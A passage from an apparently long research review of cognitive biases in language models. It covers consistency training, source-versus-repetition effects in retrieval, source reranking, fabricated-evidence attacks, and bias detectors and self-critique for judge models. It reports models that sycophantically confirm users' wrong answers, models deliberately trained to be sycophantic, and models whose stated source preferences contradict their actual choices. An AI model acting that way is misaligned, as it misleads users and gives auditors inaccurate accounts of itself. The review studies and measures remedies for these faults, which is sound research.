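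They also finetuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. This was enough to make it follow cues in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Screening the finetuning data for biased examples would not have prevented this, because the data contained none.

Later training still affects how strong the bias is. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In 12 of 13 comparisons, cues had more influence after this stage than before it. Developers' choices matter too. Meta's finetuned model and Tulu-3 start from the same pretrained Llama, but a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by 15 or 16 percentage points less in Meta's model. This fits the cross-tuning result fairly well, in that the tendency exists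 after pretraining and later training makes it stronger or weaker.

### More viewpoints in the training data

"Better data" can mean data with more viewpoints or data for consistency training. Adding viewpoints changes a model's knowledge and the opinions it can express. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a biasing cue, and can do so without adding new opinions.

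The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reasonably argues that more linguistic and cultural diversity in training data can partly reduce its biases. A related approach is pluralistic alignment, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes as serving many people's preferences at once instead of a single default set. In one form of it, Overton pluralism, a model should present every reasonable perspective on a subject. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train even fairly small models to do this.

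No study appears to have tested whether representing more viewpoints reduces cognitive bias. There is reason to doubt that it would by itself. A model could describe four positions on rent control fairly and still favor whichever one the user had just endorsed. On a question with a known answer, such as whether hydroxychloroquine treats COVID-19, including more viewpoints could even give a false claim too much weight.

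The closest experiment concerns social stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data. It measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, than to the same sentence with the opposite description. A model with no preference would score 50%.

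Mixing sources did not reliably reduce bias. On one of the two tests, a model trained on the Dolma collection scored 60.97%, and one trained on the DCLM collection scored 61.92%. A model trained on three-quarters DCLM and one-quarter Dolma scored 63.49%, worse than either. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Yahia and colleagues also tracked a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through training and found that it picked up most of its stereotyping in the first 7% of pretraining, which suggests that balancing material added near the end would come late.

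None of these mixtures was designed to represent more viewpoints, so they are not a fair test of Liu and He's proposal. But changing the sources had erratic effects even on stereotypes, which should be easier to reduce with better data than the decoy effect because they follow associations between words in the training text.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training has much more evidence behind it. Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced the version that most later work builds on in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). They asked GPT-3.5 a question and saved its reasoning and answer. They then added a cue to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B, and finetuned the model to produce the saved response anyway. This method doesn't require knowing the right answer, because it trains the model on its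 own responses.

Chua and colleagues measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For the kind of cue used in training, the figure fell from 23 to 3 percentage points. For eight other biases, it fell from 43 to 27 on average. Some of that drop came from the extra training alone, since a control model trained on similar material without cues fell to 38. Position bias barely changed, from 51% to 49%. They suggest this is because the model learned to disregard a piece of text, and position bias involves no such text.

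*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to newer models from Google. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested, and its accuracy on MMLU questions with no suggestion.

| Model | Avoided the user's wrong answer, before | After | Accuracy without a cue, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
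| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

The Gemma models improved by 10 to 13 points without losing accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only commercial model in the test, improved by about three points and lost about one point of accuracy, but it was less sycophantic to begin with. The answers have to come from the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic than before.

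These results have a serious gap. Every test cue pointed to a wrong answer, so a model that ignored users would have done very well. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) filled this gap by testing hints at both right and wrong answers. It compared four kinds of consistency training on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four reduced the influence of the trained cue, but they overcorrected: hints at the right answer lost about as much influence as hints at a wrong one. Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by using the correct answers to decide what the model should learn, but this mostly made the training less effective at reducing the influence of either kind of hint.

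The protection also depended on where the cue appeared. The training cues all came before the question, and the training usually worked well against cues placed there. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful cue-following. Putting the training cues in several places improved protection against cues at the end, but on Llama it halved the protection against cues at the start. A buyer who tests such a model with a single prompt template could easily misjudge it.

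Consistency training can also make a model worse if the model's own answers are bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave models various flaws and then applied seven consistency methods, including the one by Chua and colleagues. To make a model sycophantic, they trained it to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and it then confirmed wrong answers too. Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Most of the seven methods do not compare prompts with and without a cue, so the result is stronger evidence about training on a model's own answers than about the cue-based method in particular. It is still a reason to check a model's answers before using them as its training targets.

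### Cues that are right half the time

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose that models follow majorities and experts because those cues often go together with approval in training. If so, training data would need cases in which the majority is wrong more than it would need varied opinions. Wang and colleagues built such cases by adding claims like "90% of people choose X" to multiple-choice questions and making the claim point to the right option half of the time. They then trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, penalized following a false majority, and gave no extra reward for agreeing with a correct one.

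On 432 questions from subjects outside the training set, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 83.3% with a false majority and from 77.0% to 84.4% with no cue, so the false cue lowered accuracy by 1.1 points instead of 6.9. A true majority still raised accuracy by 7.5 points, compared with 6.8 before. This is close to what a user would want, and better than the results of the consistency methods. The even split seems to be essential. When Wang and colleagues trained only on false majorities, the share of answers that stayed the same after a true majority claim fell from 90.4% to 71.2%, because the model had learned to avoid majority answers in general.

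Part of the gain may be unrelated to bias. Before training, the model was less accurate on the plain questions than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 84.3%. Something other than a lack of knowledge probably lowered its score, perhaps the format of its answers, which the training also rewarded.

The training carried over unevenly to cues that the model had not practiced on. It raised accuracy from 45.9% to 85.0% on prompts that contained an irrelevant detail, but only from 73.1% to 75.6% on prompts that claimed research supported the wrong option. Position bias did not improve. When the correct answer came second, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9%. A developer who wants a model to compare two articles fairly would need to correct for their order separately. The method also needs questions with known answers, which are much harder to find for the day's news than for physics exams.

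## Finetuning a model so that repetition does not outweigh the source

A model should still consider the name of a source, since a birth date from a civil registry is more likely to be right than one from an anonymous account. Repetition usually deserves no weight, since a post is no more likely to be true because it appears twice in the search results. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured both influences and then trained a model to keep the influence of the source and lose most of the influence of repetition.

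The problem arises in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and puts them in the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Most chatbots with web search work this way. The fetched documents often disagree, and some are copies of one another.

### Measuring a source preference

A fair test needs facts and sources that are absent from the model's training data. Schuster and colleagues took 373 invented people, buildings, companies and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or a profession, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. They also invented the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. With no source named, the models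 chose the altered detail between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so neither version was noticeably more plausible.

Each prompt contained two tables that differed in a single value, followed by a question about that value with two possible answers, A and B. Schuster and colleagues didn't use the model's written answer. They took the probabilities it gave to the letters A and B, scaled them to add up to 1, and compared prompts with and without named sources:

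source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

One of the invented people is Sarah Kim, a small business owner. Table A gives her birth date as October 15, 1986, and table B gives it as August 14, 1987. Suppose a model gives table A's date a probability of 0.60 when neither table has a source, perhaps because it favors whatever comes first. With a civil registry named above table A and a social media user above table B, the probability rises to 0.75, so the source preference is 15 points in favor of the registry. When the order of the tables is reversed, the probability of the registry's date rises from 0.40 without sources to 0.65 with them, a preference of 25 points. The average is 20 points. Testing both orders keeps position bias from being mistaken for trust in a source.

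All 13 models favored a table with a source over one marked as having none. Eleven ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and the combined ranking was government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The circulation effect vanished when Schuster and colleagues relabeled the figure as an article ID, so the models were not simply favoring larger numbers. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

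The ranking mostly stayed the same when the models could also say that the question can't be answered. Few of them gave that option much probability, although nothing in the prompt settled the conflict. When the sources were named, Qwen2.5-32B gave it an average probability of 45.8%, but the smallest OLMo 2 model gave it 0.2%.

### How repetition reverses the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a claim from social media, the weakest source, and added support for that claim in three ways. The results table shows how much each kind of support changed the source preference, averaged over the models.

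| Support for the social media claim | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.90 points |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.04 points |
| Two accounts, named together above a single table | 6.17 points |

Either kind of repeated table made every model favor the social media claim. When the two accounts shared a single table, the models still favored the government's claim. Repeated text therefore influenced the models much more than the number of people making the claim did. Repetition may also explain some of the apparent bandwagon bias in other experiments, and anyone could exploit it by publishing the same text several times.

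People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) traces it to a 1977 experiment in which college students rated 60 statements in three sessions, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated. Familiar statements are easier to take in, and the usual explanation is that people mistake that ease for truth.

Newer models may be less vulnerable. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found in *What Counts as Evidence?* that repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2.0 percentage points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report changed them by 5.7 points. When the second report rested on separate evidence, the choices changed by 58.7 points. A careful reader would respond in roughly the same way. However, none of the scenarios involved a conflict between a government and social media, so the results don't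 show that a newer model would pass Schuster and colleagues' test.

### Training a model to discount repetition

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let mere repetition influence the choice. This generally weakened the repetition bias, but only the largest Llama consistently returned to its original ranking.

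They then finetuned Gemma-3-4B by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities. Teacher and student start out as the same model here, and only the student changes. Each training example is a conflict between a newspaper and a private individual, written as two prompts. The plain prompt has each table once, while the other repeats one of the two, chosen at random. The teacher answers only the plain prompt. The student answers both, and training pushes both of its answers toward the teacher's:

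loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain, student on plain) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain, student on repeated)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the teacher gives the newspaper's answer a probability of 0.70, but the student, given the individual's table twice, gives it 0.40. Then D is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.40) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.60), or 0.18. If training raises the student's probability to 0.68, D drops to about 0.001. The first term of the loss keeps the student from changing its answers to ordinary prompts, and the last 200 training steps use only that term.

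The finetuning procedure used 1,500 examples built from 12 of the invented entities and took less than an hour on one graphics card. It also doesn't require correct answers, unlike the reinforcement learning that Wang and colleagues used against false majorities.

Schuster and colleagues tested the finetuned model on the other 361 entities, with government and social media sources that the training had not included. They also added an instruction to assess credibility. The figures are in points of source preference, averaged over seven training runs.

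| Conflict | Preference for government, before | After | Shift from repetition, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 29.6 | 21.5 | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Government against social media | 3.4 | 9.1 | 33.2 | 7.2 |

Repetition bias fell by 79.2% in the first conflict and 78.3% in the second. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference in the first conflict, and its preference grew in the second. Before training, repetition affected the answer more than the source did in both conflicts. After training, the source had the larger effect, though by only about two points against social media.

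The original model was tested with its ordinary prompt and the finetuned model with the credibility instruction, so the comparison doesn't show how much the finetuning contributed by itself. It also covers only one small model choosing between two letters.

Real corroboration is a harder problem. After training, the student gave two accounts with separate tables little more weight than two accounts named above one table. That is right if one account copied the other, but two witnesses who each saw an accident should count for more than one. The training examples repeated tables word for word, so the student could not learn to distinguish a copy from an independent report. The consistency methods that Gupta and colleagues tested overcorrected in much the same way. Deleting duplicates before the model reads them would work for identical tables, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge, but copies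 on the web are often reworded, and a filter that ignores sources might delete the copy from the better source.

### Why asking a model which source it trusts is a poor audit

Asking a model which sources it prefers can give auditors a different result from these experiments. Schuster and colleagues also asked 13 models directly, with questions such as which of two named sources they would rate as more credible. They covered 15 contrasts between sources on each model, for 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as the preference shown by its choices but significantly stronger. In another 38, both preferences were significant but in opposite directions.

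So an auditor who relied on the stated answers would have got the direction backwards in about one case in five. The errors were concentrated in the models that behaved unusually, which are the most important ones for an auditor to find. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B were the only two models whose choices favored younger people over older ones, and both stated the opposite preference when asked.

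Earlier models had the same gap. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of real web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. How convincing a model rated a passage had little to do with how often its answer agreed with that passage. The passage's relevance to the question affected the answer much more than scientific references or a neutral tone did.

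Zhang and colleagues located the gap more precisely. In their scenarios, two sources disagree. One was right in seven of its last eight reports, the other in four of eight. They asked each model to identify the source with the better record and, in a separate conversation, to choose which claim to support. Then they swapped the records and counted how often the model's choices changed to match.

| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
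|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

If exactly one source is right and their errors are independent, the odds favor the better source by (7/8 × 4/8) to (1/8 × 4/8), or seven to one. A model that has to choose should therefore follow the better source every time, as GPT-6 Sol did. GPT-5.4 recognized the better source just as reliably but made almost no use of that knowledge when choosing.

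More explicit prompts helped some models. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B, and listing them by source with a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never exceeded 0.6 points. Models can also fail to account for an explicit reliability figure. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that two models shifted toward a predictor's answer to a multiple-choice question even though the prompt gave the predictor's reliability as 0%, which is a reason to rule that answer out.

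### Weighting sources outside the model

Developers can also leave the model alone and change which documents it reads. A standard retrieval program ranks documents by how similar their text is to the question. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply that similarity by a fixed reliability value for the type of source:

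score = similarity × reliability

The researchers chose the reliability values by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for AI-generated text. The table applies these values to five imaginary documents about whether antibiotics help against flu.

| Document | Similarity | Reliability | Score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1 | 4 |
| Blog | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 2 | 3 |
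| News article | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 3 | 2 |
| Peer-reviewed study | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 4 | 1 |
| Government page on travel vaccines | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 5 | 5 |

The study moves from fourth place to first, while the government page stays last because it is off topic. If the model receives only the top two documents, the forum post is not among them.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried this on 120 health documents and ten questions. Precision@5, the share of the top five results that are relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or about one more relevant document per question. This is an odd measure of success because they defined relevance by topic, regardless of source, and a source's reliability does not indicate its topic. The gain probably means that the reliable documents in this small collection happened to be on topic more often.

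Ten misleading documents planted in the collection took up 32% of the top five places before the change and 28% after it, but on two of the ten questions their share rose from 20% to 40%. All ten were correctly labeled as user-generated or AI-generated text. A publisher who passed off a false page as a government report would escape the penalty.

Reranking still has practical advantages over finetuning. It works with closed commercial models, anyone can inspect the reliability values, and a hospital and a newsroom can each set their own. But it doesn't remove repeated text. Five copies of the same blog post get the same score and can fill all five places, so the model may still receive the repetition that swayed it in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. The two remedies would have to be used together, and neither team tested that combination.

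### Are the existing preferences worth keeping?

Like consistency training, this kind of distillation preserves a model's errors. If the model favors the wrong sources, Schuster and colleagues' method makes it do so more consistently. Any preferences the model learned in pretraining would largely remain, and the cross-tuning experiment traced much of the variation in cognitive biases to that stage.

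Schuster and colleagues describe the models' ranking without recommending it, and write that no ranking is perfect for every context. Lobbyists can capture institutions, and a marginalized person's account may be more accurate than the official one. Expertise also depends on the subject. In a 1951 experiment they cite, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which reverses the models' ranking of newspapers above individuals. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) likewise treats it as a central limit of giving each source a single rating that a source's reliability depends on the claim. The reliability values used in reranking have the same limit, but a person can at least see and change them.

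Models also responded poorly to differences between real sources in a direct test. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news outlet gave a different figure, and asked again. The size of the revision correlated at only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 1 would be a perfect match. Larger and newer models, up to GPT-5, did no better on reliability. This is consistent with the clear ranking Schuster and colleagues found, since telling a civil registry from an anonymous account is much easier than telling a careful newspaper from a careless one.

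*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested how well models perceive authority. It used 10,000 web domains with scores from PageRank, an algorithm that rates a site by how many important sites link to it. Five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters judged the domains, sometimes from the name alone and sometimes with text from the page. Qwen3-32B did best, with a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank.

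The better models picked the more authoritative of two domains about 99% of the time when the domains' scores were very different, but when the scores were nearly equal, the best accuracy from domain names alone was 52%. Adding page text raised that to 84%, but it usually made the ranking of longer lists worse, perhaps because seeing several pages of text at once drew the models' attention to style.

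Even this rough sense of authority improved accuracy. Yao and colleagues gave the models 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects prone to misinformation, each with ten web pages chosen to mix prominent and obscure sites. With all ten pages, the models answered between 51% and 58% correctly, barely better than guessing. When a model first scored the web addresses for authority and kept only the top page, accuracy rose to between 63% and 77%. Keeping the most relevant page instead lowered accuracy for four of the five models. Gains may be much smaller on other tests. In *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model first assess the trustworthiness of documents raised its score on a test of common misconceptions only from 85.03 to 85.19.

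PageRank is a doubtful standard of truth, however, because it scores sites higher when many others link to them. Yao and colleagues note that a respected specialist blog can therefore score below a news aggregator. Their benchmark shows that models can recognize prominence, but prominence already influences how models revise their answers more than reliability does. A model could do well on AuthorityBench and still favor a famous tabloid over an obscure medical journal.

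### When the evidence itself is fabricated

Knowing whom to trust helps only a little when a false claim comes with convincing evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims and invent evidence for them. In three separate roles, the model drafted the evidence, identified conflicts with known facts, and rewrote the draft until the conflicts were gone. Seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5.

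On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average belief rating was 1.94 without evidence and 1.72 with the first drafts of the fabricated evidence, so crude fabrication made it slightly more skeptical. The rating rose to 3.91 after three rounds of rewriting. Belief rose by an average of 93.0% across the seven models and by 119.6% for GPT-5. When users asked for advice on related matters, the evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations.

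Human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated items credible, and a model that can't look anything up has some reason to respond to credible evidence, so not all of this is cognitive bias. Wan and colleagues' remedy is a warning, written by another model, that describes the deceptive intent behind the evidence. It lowered belief by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models involved. But every claim in the experiment was false, as in the early tests of consistency training, so blanket distrust would also have scored well. To show that the intent is recognizable, they had GPT-5 check whether the items supported their claims, and about 99% did. This check doesn't separate deceptive evidence from honest evidence, which also supports its claim.

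Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, ran the missing comparison on evidence that a model could check for itself. They put one dissenting analyst in a workplace chat with three other sources. In one version, the analyst reports a customer retention rate of about 75% from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, when it should be about 3.5 points wide for that sample. All six models named the flaw at least 95% of the time when asked to review the claim by itself, but they seldom acted on it in the chat. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the analyst, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones.

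Instructions that named the exact checks to perform cut Opus's reliance on the impossible statistics to 0.28. They also cut its reliance on the valid ones to 0.50, so an honest analyst would have lost about a quarter of their influence. The same instructions made Qwen and OLMo models rely more on both kinds of statistics.

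## A trained bias detector compared with a model that checks its own judgment

A developer who can't retrain a judge model or control the documents it reads can still check its verdicts. This approach resembles the second remedy that Liu and He propose, an algorithm that detects and corrects bias during judgment. One way is to use a bias detector, a separate model trained to identify biased verdicts. Two other methods need fewer resources because they use only the judge itself. A warning prompt names the bias before the model judges, and in self-critique the model examines its verdict afterward and may revise it.

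### How the detector learns to recognize bias

In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) built the Reasoning-based Bias Detector for position bias, bandwagon bias, verbosity bias (favoring the longer answer) and sentiment bias (favoring an answer for its cheerful tone). For each bias, they prepared 500 ordinary questions with answers to choose from and a biased version of each.

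The test for verbosity bias used school math problems, each with a correct worked solution and a wrong one from a small model. The biased version kept only the final number of the correct solution, so a bare "25" appeared beside a paragraph of incorrect arithmetic. The test for bandwagon bias added a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer the worse answer, and the test for position bias swapped the two answers. For sentiment bias, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answer to a science question in a sad or frustrated tone and the wrong answers in a happy one.

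A verdict counts as biased if the judge got the ordinary version right and the biased version wrong. This definition fits position bias poorly. Over 500 questions, swapping the answers turned 54 of GPT-4o's right verdicts into wrong ones and 67 of its wrong verdicts into right ones. The order decided the outcome in all 121 cases, but the definition counts only the first 54 as biased.

A larger reasoning model then read each biased question, the judge's verdict, the judge's name and the type of bias to look for, and wrote an analysis ending in yes or no. Yang and colleagues kept the analyses that reached the right conclusion, about 1,670, and used them to finetune four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The analyses compare the answers and take the judge's capability into account. In one example, the detector wrote that GPT-4o-mini is a smaller model and may therefore lean on majority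 opinion.

Written reasoning mattered both for training the detector and for correcting the judges. A version of the detector trained only on yes-or-no labels learned the shortcut of treating the shorter answer as correct. On a test where the longer answer was always correct, its accuracy dropped to zero, while the version trained on full analyses remained accurate. On the verbosity questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 71.6% to only 76.4% when it received just the detector's yes or no, but to 91.2% when it also received the analysis.

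In use, the detector works in a loop. After the judge gives a verdict, the detector reads it with the question and the answers, then writes an analysis. If the detector finds bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again, though it can keep its original answer. The detector then checks the new verdict. The loop ends when the detector finds no bias or after a set number of rounds. The method works with closed commercial models because it doesn't require changing the judge.

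### The gains on older judges

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on eight judges from 2024: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, and three sizes of Llama 3.1. The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the judges' accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points. It raised consistency, the share of questions a judge got right in both the ordinary and the biased version, by 10.9 points. Accuracy rose most on verbosity bias, by 37.2 points, compared with 9.9 for bandwagon bias and 8.5 for sentiment bias. Warnings raised accuracy much less than the detector did. On the verbosity questions, a warning raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 56.2% to 57.6%, while the detector raised it to 94.0%.

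Removing bias can't explain all of this gain. Llama-3.1-8B answered 47.4% of the ordinary math questions correctly and 20.2% of the biased ones. Removing the bias should have restored its accuracy to about 47%, but with the detector it reached 92.0%. The detector must have contributed something else, either by solving the problems itself or by learning that a bare number is usually right. GPT-4o's result is easier to interpret because with the detector it scored 91.2% on the biased questions, almost the same as its 92.0% on the ordinary ones.

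A larger share of the detector's alarms would be false in practice than in its own test, where half of the verdicts were biased. In that test, it caught 78.0% of the biased verdicts and 84.4% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it flagged about 14% of the unbiased verdicts. But bandwagon claims, for example, misled the eight judges in only 12.5% of cases, or 125 out of every 1,000 verdicts. If the detector performed as it did in the test, it would catch about 98 of those 125 and raise about 126 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be wrong. A false alarm does no harm if the judge keeps its answer, but it still requires another round. The detector also adds 6.6 seconds and about a quarter of a cent per verdict.

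### The same detector on newer judges

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the 8-billion-parameter detector with warnings and self-critique on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b (an open-weight model from OpenAI) and Google's Gemma 4 26B. It tests the four biases from the earlier work plus authority bias, confidence bias (favoring assertive phrasing) and formatting bias (favoring a professional layout), with 500 questions for each.

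For self-critique, the model received its own verdict and a description of the bias, reasoned about whether the bias had influenced the verdict, and then decided again. The detector's analysis was added at the same point in this procedure, so the two methods differed only in the source of the critique. The table covers four of the seven biases. The figures are accuracy, except for position bias, where they are the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

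| Bias | Judge | Unaided | Warning | Self-critique | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| Authority | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Authority | Gemma 4 | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |
| Position | Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 82.0% |
| Position | gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| Position | Gemma 4 | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 60.4% |
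| Bandwagon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Bandwagon | gpt-oss-120b | 88.4% | 89.0% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Bandwagon | Gemma 4 | 90.2% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 92.6% |
| Verbosity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Verbosity | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Verbosity | Gemma 4 | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% | 89.4% |

The unaided score averaged 86.2% across the seven biases and three judges. The detector raised it to 86.7%, the warning to 89.6% and self-critique to 90.8%. Self-critique scored highest in 14 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, and the detector in only one. Differences of about one point mean little, since a point is five questions. For example, Opus's self-critique score on position bias is 91.8% in the main results and 92.6% in a later comparison that apparently used the same procedure.

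Yin and colleagues attribute the detector's weakness to unfamiliar biases, because it lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations of a judge and a new bias. Their figures only partly support this. The detector improved all three judges on authority bias, even though that bias was new to it. The largest drop was in Gemma's consistency on position bias, which fell from 83.7% to 60.4% even though the detector had been trained on that bias.

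Position bias may be hard to detect this way because a single verdict contains almost no evidence of it. A judge that picks the first answer because it is better gives the same verdict as one that picks it because it comes first. A detector that flags the verdict for one order of the answers but not the other can make a consistent judge inconsistent. The labels also missed more than half of the GPT-4o verdicts that were driven by answer order, which probably made detection worse. For this bias, it's simpler to ask the judge twice with the answers swapped and treat a disagreement as a tie.

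The detector's age probably matters too. It was trained on the mistakes of 2024 judges, and an 8-billion-parameter model may not help Claude Opus 4.6 much. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a version trained on the new biases would probably do better.

The self-critique prompt named the bias to look for, an advantage that ordinary users lack. When the prompt asked Opus only about "any systematic bias", the average gain from self-critique across the seven biases fell from 3.1 points to 1.8. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) proposes an even more general prompt, which is to follow any answer with the question in the paper's title. In one example, ChatGPT described the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people given more options choose less often or are less happy with their choice. It mentioned that the evidence for the effect is disputed only after the follow-up question. Hills presents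 example chats and did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear how often the question makes a model abandon a correct answer.

### Why self-critique missed most of the authority errors

Without help, Opus chose the wrong answer on 106 of the 500 authority questions. Self-critique corrected 28 of these errors, and the warning corrected 62. The warning's overall accuracy implies that it also introduced about three new errors.

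One question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in the *Lancet* had confirmed. The correct answer said, without much certainty, that there is no link between the vaccine and autism. The wrong answer stated that Wakefield had documented one in a 1998 *Lancet* paper. Opus chose the wrong answer. In its critique, it noted that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but it kept its choice and called the verdict unbiased because the chosen answer addressed the question more directly.

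Yin and colleagues describe this as the typical failure. The critic has to establish why the judge chose an answer, which is harder than establishing whether the answer is true. The instructions made the problem worse by telling the critic to classify ambiguous cases as unbiased. The judge had also given its choice without an explanation, so the critic had almost no evidence to work from.

A judge model's written explanation might not help a critic much in detecting bias. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judge models favored answers labeled as new over those labeled as old, and answers labeled as human-written over those labeled as machine-written, but none of their explanations mentioned the labels.

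The problem was apparently not that Opus defended its own work. When Yin and colleagues told it that the verdict came from a different model, the results changed by at most 0.8 points on any bias. Asking Opus to check whether the chosen answer was true would probably have caught the Wakefield error, but that would be closer to answering the question again than to checking for bias.

### A test that rewards distrust of citations

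The warning's lead on authority bias may have another explanation. Yin and colleagues built the authority questions by having a Llama model add invented citations and scholarly jargon to every wrong answer and rewrite every correct answer in a casual or hesitant voice. A judge that always rejected the answer with the citation would therefore score 100% without reading the question.

The warning nearly recommends this. It tells the judge that fake citations don't make an answer more correct, and that a casual or unsure answer may still be right. That is good general advice, but on this test it also describes which answer to pick. The confidence and formatting tests have the same one-sided design, and their warnings match it.

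Yin and colleagues report that self-critique never turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in the authority test, and conclude that overcorrection does not explain self-critique's smaller gain. But the test can't show whether any of the methods overcorrects, because none of its sound answers had a citation.

The authority test also isn't paired, because the judges never saw the same answers without the citations. Some of Opus's 106 errors may be ordinary mistakes, and others may come from the hesitant wording of the correct answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports authority bias rates of only 3.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than Opus 4.6, and 5.6% for o4-mini. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but Opus's error rate of 21.2% gives some reason to suspect that fake citations were not the only cause.

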